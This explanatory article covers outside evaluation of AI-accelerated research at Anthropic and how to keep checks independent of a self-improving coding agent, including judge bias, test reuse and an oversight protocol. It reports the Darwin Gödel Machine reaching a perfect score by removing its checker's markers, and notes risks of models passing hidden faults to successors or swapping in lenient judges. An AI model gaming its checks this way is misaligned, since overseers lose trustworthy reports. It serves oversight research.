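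If copies of one model write and check the work on its successor, they could pass on a hidden fault even if the company's models are improving at a constant pace. Acceleration makes this worse mainly by leaving people less time to notice faults between one model and the next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

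### Evaluators inside the company

That disagreement is about a grade the company gave itself. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a point that only someone with access to both versions could have made.

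In May, METR (2026) had also objected that Anthropic's previous report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

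In September, Anthropic committed to a more permanent arrangement. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary, reports that the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. Alongside the commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

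Work on METR's November assessment began well before that commitment and is separate from the embedded evaluators, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He considers it a good illustration of why embedded evaluators are useful. By early November, the assessment had shown what outsiders with unusual access can find, but not yet whether the new arrangement works.

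METR's staff worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, held around 15 interviews, and saw benchmark scores for models that the company hadn't released. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times given in a slightly earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, because it includes those newer models. An outsider who tested only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

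Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, which they do. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster, increasing the risk that METR was assessing. His argument is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, much as they previously relied on Anthropic's.

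METR takes no payment for such work, which gives it less reason to please the company. But it works there by invitation, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Anthropic also gave METR free tokens for the assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

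## Which checks stay independent of the model they check?

Few companies can bring in outside evaluators for 11 weeks, as Anthropic did with METR. A team that runs a bug-fixing agent can choose from cheaper checks, which differ in how much they share with the model that designed the harness. The table lists the checks that share the most first.

| Check | What it still shares with the designer | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
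|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new conversation | All its weights | Leniency towards its own recent work, gaps in its own tests | Extra computation |
| Another model of the same family | Much of its training and taste | Quirks of one version | Extra computation |
| A model from another developer | Misconceptions common to most models | Preference for the designer's family, some shared errors | Extra computation, possibly a weaker checker |
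| A panel of models from several developers | Misconceptions common to most models | Quirks of any single judge | Several times the computation |
| An executable test written by other people | Nothing, until the designer starts adapting to it | Shared errors on work that a computer can check | Engineers' time, and wear from reuse |
| Human experts | Very little | Shared errors on work that has no automatic test | Slow, expensive and inconsistent |

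This ranks independence and not usefulness. A good tester with the designer's own weights can catch more than a poor one from elsewhere.

### A copy that hasn't seen the work

Sion and April (2026) measured how much a check gains from a new conversation alone in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services, such as one for booking rooms, along with its own tests. A new copy of Sonnet then wrote more tests without access to the first copy's conversation, reasoning or tests. In the full procedure, the new copy first wrote tests from the written specification alone. The researchers froze those tests, then showed it the code and let it add others. They ran all the tests on 46 altered versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault.

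| Who wrote the tests | What the tester worked from | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Its own conversation and code | 85.1% |
| A new copy of Sonnet | The specification | 90.6% |
| A new copy of Sonnet | The specification and the code | 93.7% |
| A new copy of Sonnet | The specification first, then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | The specification first, then the code | 85.1% |

The builder didn't test some of the behavior its code got right. For instance, it correctly tied a payment's retry key to the user instead of the login session, but never tested this. Its tests missed the fault of tying the key to the session, and a similar fault, in all ten chances, while the copy that followed the full procedure caught them in six.

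The copy that saw the code from the start did slightly better than the one that never saw it, so hiding the code doesn't explain the improvement. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing code made tests worse, but they showed models faulty programs, whereas every program Sonnet wrote here was correct. The copies that saw the code were also given extra help, because they were shown small changes to the program that their tests had failed to catch. A company can't know beforehand whether its agent's code is faulty, so it is safer to write some tests first and then look at the code.

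So testing in a separate conversation can be enough without a different model, at least when the problem is incomplete tests. Using GPT-5.5 added nothing, but with only one pair of models compared, it may have been the weaker tester. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the builder misreads the specification, because Sonnet never did, so there was no misreading for its copy to share. Extra effort may also explain part of the gain. The new copies used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens per service, and the builder got no comparable allowance to improve its own tests.

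One result does relate to misreadings. When the new copy had only the specification, it nearly always reported at least one point as unclear. In the late-fee example, a tester like this might ask whether "after 30 days" includes day 30.

Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the new testers' tests rejected correct behavior. But a single bad test can block a release, and the tests from the full procedure blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. The researchers' own test runner had also made hundreds of valid tests fail, which they discovered only because the builder objected.

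### Relatives, outsiders and panels

Another model from the same family has different weights but may favor similar answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested this in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared the families' answers to 194 prompts in all six pairings and in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers.

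Because every judge saw every pair, the researchers could separate family preference from quality. The Qwen and Yi judges each sided with their own family's answers 7.6 points more often than the other three judges did. The Qwen judge sided with Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, counting reversed verdicts as half, and the Yi judge sided with Yi's 49.7% of the time. The other three judges sided with Qwen's answers 54.4% of the time and with Yi's 42.1%. The Yi judge's rate looks fair on its own, so its preference shows only in comparison with the other judges.

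All four judges favored text from their own model family, by 3.4 points for Llama up to 8.4 for Gemma. The effect didn't shrink when the analysis included human judgments of quality. The judges also found the words in their own family's text easier to predict. Adjusting for this predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%, although predictable text might also be better in some way that the human readers missed.

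These are old models, and they were poor judges in another respect. When the two answers swapped places, 55.4% of the verdicts changed. At least some of the judges were influenced by the order of the answers, because indecision alone can't produce a figure that high. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

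The finding on families means that a panel's composition can decide the result. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, the verdict differed from that of a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. A balanced panel has one judge from each candidate's family. This isn't possible when a company compares its engineers' harness with one that Claude designed, because the engineers have no model family. The company should therefore leave Claude models off that panel.

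A balanced panel can still be wrong, because its members may all make the same mistake. If *n* equally good judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores removes only as much error as this number of independent judges would:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, three judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, nine are worth 2.6, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3. Awuni and colleagues cite Guneet Kohli's paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*, and by this formula the numbers in its title would mean a correlation of about 0.44. A bias that every judge shares doesn't average out at all, as Zhou's unanimous panel showed.

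An outside model is still useful for checking a gain that another model has measured. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model revised an agent's instructions for writing reviews, guided by grades from Gemini-3-Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written reviews, the average still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so the gain wasn't only due to how Gemini grades. Instructions curated by experts scored 0.78.

### Tests and experts

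An executable test that other people wrote is the most independent check that is practical to run in every round of a loop. How convincing a patch looks doesn't affect the test's result, so λ, the share of the development judge's bias that the auditor also has, is close to zero.

The program that reads the results can still be wrong. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes this problem for agents that analyze data and report an answer somewhere in a long output. A strict program recognized 60 percentage points more of the correct answers when it looked near certain keywords instead of taking the last number in the output. A model used as a more lenient grader recognized 70 of 72 correct answers. Neither grader accepted a wrong answer in the sample. The full procedure combines both graders with people who check short excerpts, to limit the human work.

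Human judgment matters most for questions no program can check, such as whether a patch will be easy to maintain. Human reviewers are independent of the model but not very consistent. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers with graduate training label 400 pairs of answers. They excluded one of the three for poor-quality work, and the other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs. Experts also lose some independence if they read only the agent's summary of what it did. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed are meant to have direct access to systems and data, so they would not have to rely on such a summary.

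### How to reuse hidden tests

Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a loop uses them to accept or reject a change, the designer gets a little information about them, and after many rounds the designer's proposals may suit those particular tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule called REUSE that accounts for this and limits *false promotions*, in which the loop accepts a version that isn't better.

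As in SEAL, the designer receives only the decision, not the scores. Its next proposal can then depend on the hidden tasks only through the sequence of past decisions, and the possible sequences can be counted. If the loop tests one candidate per round and has accepted two in nine rounds, there are 36 possible sequences. REUSE accounts for the comparisons that would have followed from all 36.

It does so by dividing up a total permitted chance of error, α. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

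δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

Here C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place *p* promotions among the earlier rounds. These shares add up to at most α over all rounds and possible histories. So if α is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

To compare two versions, REUSE looks only at the hidden tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the new version were no better, it would win each of these with a probability of at most one half, like a coin toss. Suppose the versions differ on 30 tasks. In the first round, with one candidate, δ is 0.05/4 = 1.25%, and the new version has to win 22 of the 30. In the tenth round, after two promotions, δ is about 0.0001%, and it has to win 28. (REUSE spends part of each share on estimating the size of the gain, which this example ignores.)

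In the live experiments, a small Qwen model spent 200 rounds revising a program that classifies forest land. The researchers used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each promotion was real. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the rules that current self-improving systems use, compared with none of roughly 270 under REUSE.

REUSE made almost no difference to the final programs' performance. With 2,000 hidden examples, REUSE improved performance by 7.02 points, and simply promoting the highest scorer improved it by 7.04. Later gains apparently made up for the false promotions. REUSE does provide a record of improvements that people can believe, which matters if a company wants to make claims about its loop.

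That record would require more resources for a coding agent, a case Sun and colleagues haven't tested. By their formula, with 1,000 hidden bugs and versions whose results differ on a fifth of them, REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 4.5 points in the first round and 7.6 points in the tenth. It would usually reject smaller improvements, even real ones. It also protects only against luck and overfitting, so if the hidden tests reward the wrong thing, REUSE will still certify versions that get better at it.

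### Letting the judge change

A judge that was strict enough for early versions may be too easy on later ones. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that evaluation should improve automatically along with the system, and *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets metrics and skills develop together. The danger is that a loop able to replace its judge may swap a strict one for a lenient one.

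*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a fixed outside reference, such as Olympiad proofs graded by people. One judge scores all the work for a period while the loop develops possible replacements for it. At the end, a new judge takes over only if it scores higher than the old one on the reference. If one does, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge, because mixing two judges' scores would make versions impossible to compare.

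If *Q* is a judge's true score on the reference and every estimate of it is within η, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement judge can be at most 6 points worse than the judge it replaces. That limit applies only to the kinds of work represented in the reference, and other work can still fool the new judge.

Something like this happened in Iacob and colleagues' experiment on scientific papers, where the reference was human decisions to accept or reject. A reviewer from a baseline system accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. In their own system, they therefore collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones.

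The new reviewer treated both groups alike but was too strict with both, since human reviewers had accepted half of those human papers. The method also assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, so a judge that recognized a good one would get a lower score.

### Choosing changes without running evaluations

Another way to protect a test is never to use it to choose between versions of a system. Ren and colleagues built a coding agent that relies instead on fixed scripts and the model's own reading of the code. In each round, the model writes seven separate revisions of the current agent, then combines the compatible ideas into one new version. The scripts check all eight versions, and the combined one replaces the current agent only if it passes.

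The table shows average results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The two rivals used scores on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Ren and colleagues | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
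| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |

The rivals lead on SWE-bench Pro by one or two tasks, and their large gains there almost disappeared on the other benchmarks. All three columns for the agent that never used task scores come from tasks that did not influence its choices.

Reading code helped only when combined with running it. Without the scripts, the average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a designer revising its own tools did worse than the starting harness unless it could test its drafts. The loop also doesn't detect its own mistakes. In one run that the researchers examined afterwards, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates but fell twice along the way.

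Running all seven revisions on 30 tasks instead, and keeping the best, gave a higher score on SWE-bench Pro (91.7%) but lower scores on the other two. That comparison rests on a single run. A company that can run only a few hidden tests might reasonably let the model choose by reading and save the tests for the end.

### A protocol for the bug-fixing agent

Suppose the company lets one model run the bug-fixer and redesign its harness, and wants to know whether ten rounds of redesign have improved the bug-fixer. The bug counts below are illustrative.

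| Job | Who does it | What they work from | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The executor's own model, working inside the harness it revises | 150 development bugs with full logs | All other bugs, their tests and their scores |
| Testing each patch | A new copy of the model, plus a model from another developer | The bug report first, then the patch | The executor's conversation and reasoning |
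| Accepting changes | A fixed program that applies REUSE | Engineers' tests for 1,000 hidden bugs | The designer's arguments for the change |
| Final audit | Engineers' tests, plus two engineers who read patches | 500 newer bugs that nobody has used | Which version wrote which patch |

The designer can test any number of drafts on the development bugs, but it submits only one per round and receives only a yes or no. The scoring code and logging run where the agent can't edit them, because the Darwin Gödel Machine reached a perfect score by removing the markers its checker relied on.

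The testers give the executor an example of what went wrong, but not the test itself. If the executor disputes a failure, an engineer settles the dispute. The same testers test every version, and their verdicts don't count towards promotion. If a model also judges whether patches are easy to maintain, the company replaces it only with one that agrees better with engineers' grades on a fixed set of patches. The new judge then regrades the earlier versions.

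The company runs the whole loop five times from the same starting harness, opens the audit bugs only after all five runs have finished, and reports all five results. When Wang and colleagues repeated one design method, the results had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much variation, the average of five runs has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 5.5 for three runs. The choice of audit bugs adds some further uncertainty.

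The main comparison is between the final harnesses and the starting one, using the same model and the same budget per bug. To account for the computation spent on design, the company also needs what *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls a budget-matched comparator. For instance, the original designer could write ten separate revisions of the starting harness, and the company could keep the one that does best on the development bugs. It would repeat this five times, as with the loop, and add computation as needed to match the loop's total.

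To check maintainability, two engineers each read the same 100 patches from the old and new versions in random order, and a third settles disagreements. At 15 minutes per patch, the two engineers need 50 hours in total, which is manageable once but too much for every round.

If the company also wants to claim that its agent has become a better designer, it needs a swap test between the agent's first version and a final one, with five runs for each. If those runs vary as much as Wang and colleagues' did, the measured difference between the two designers will have a margin of error of about 3.2 points, which is too large to confirm an advantage like the 2.3 points that the MetaRSI researchers reported for their updated designer.
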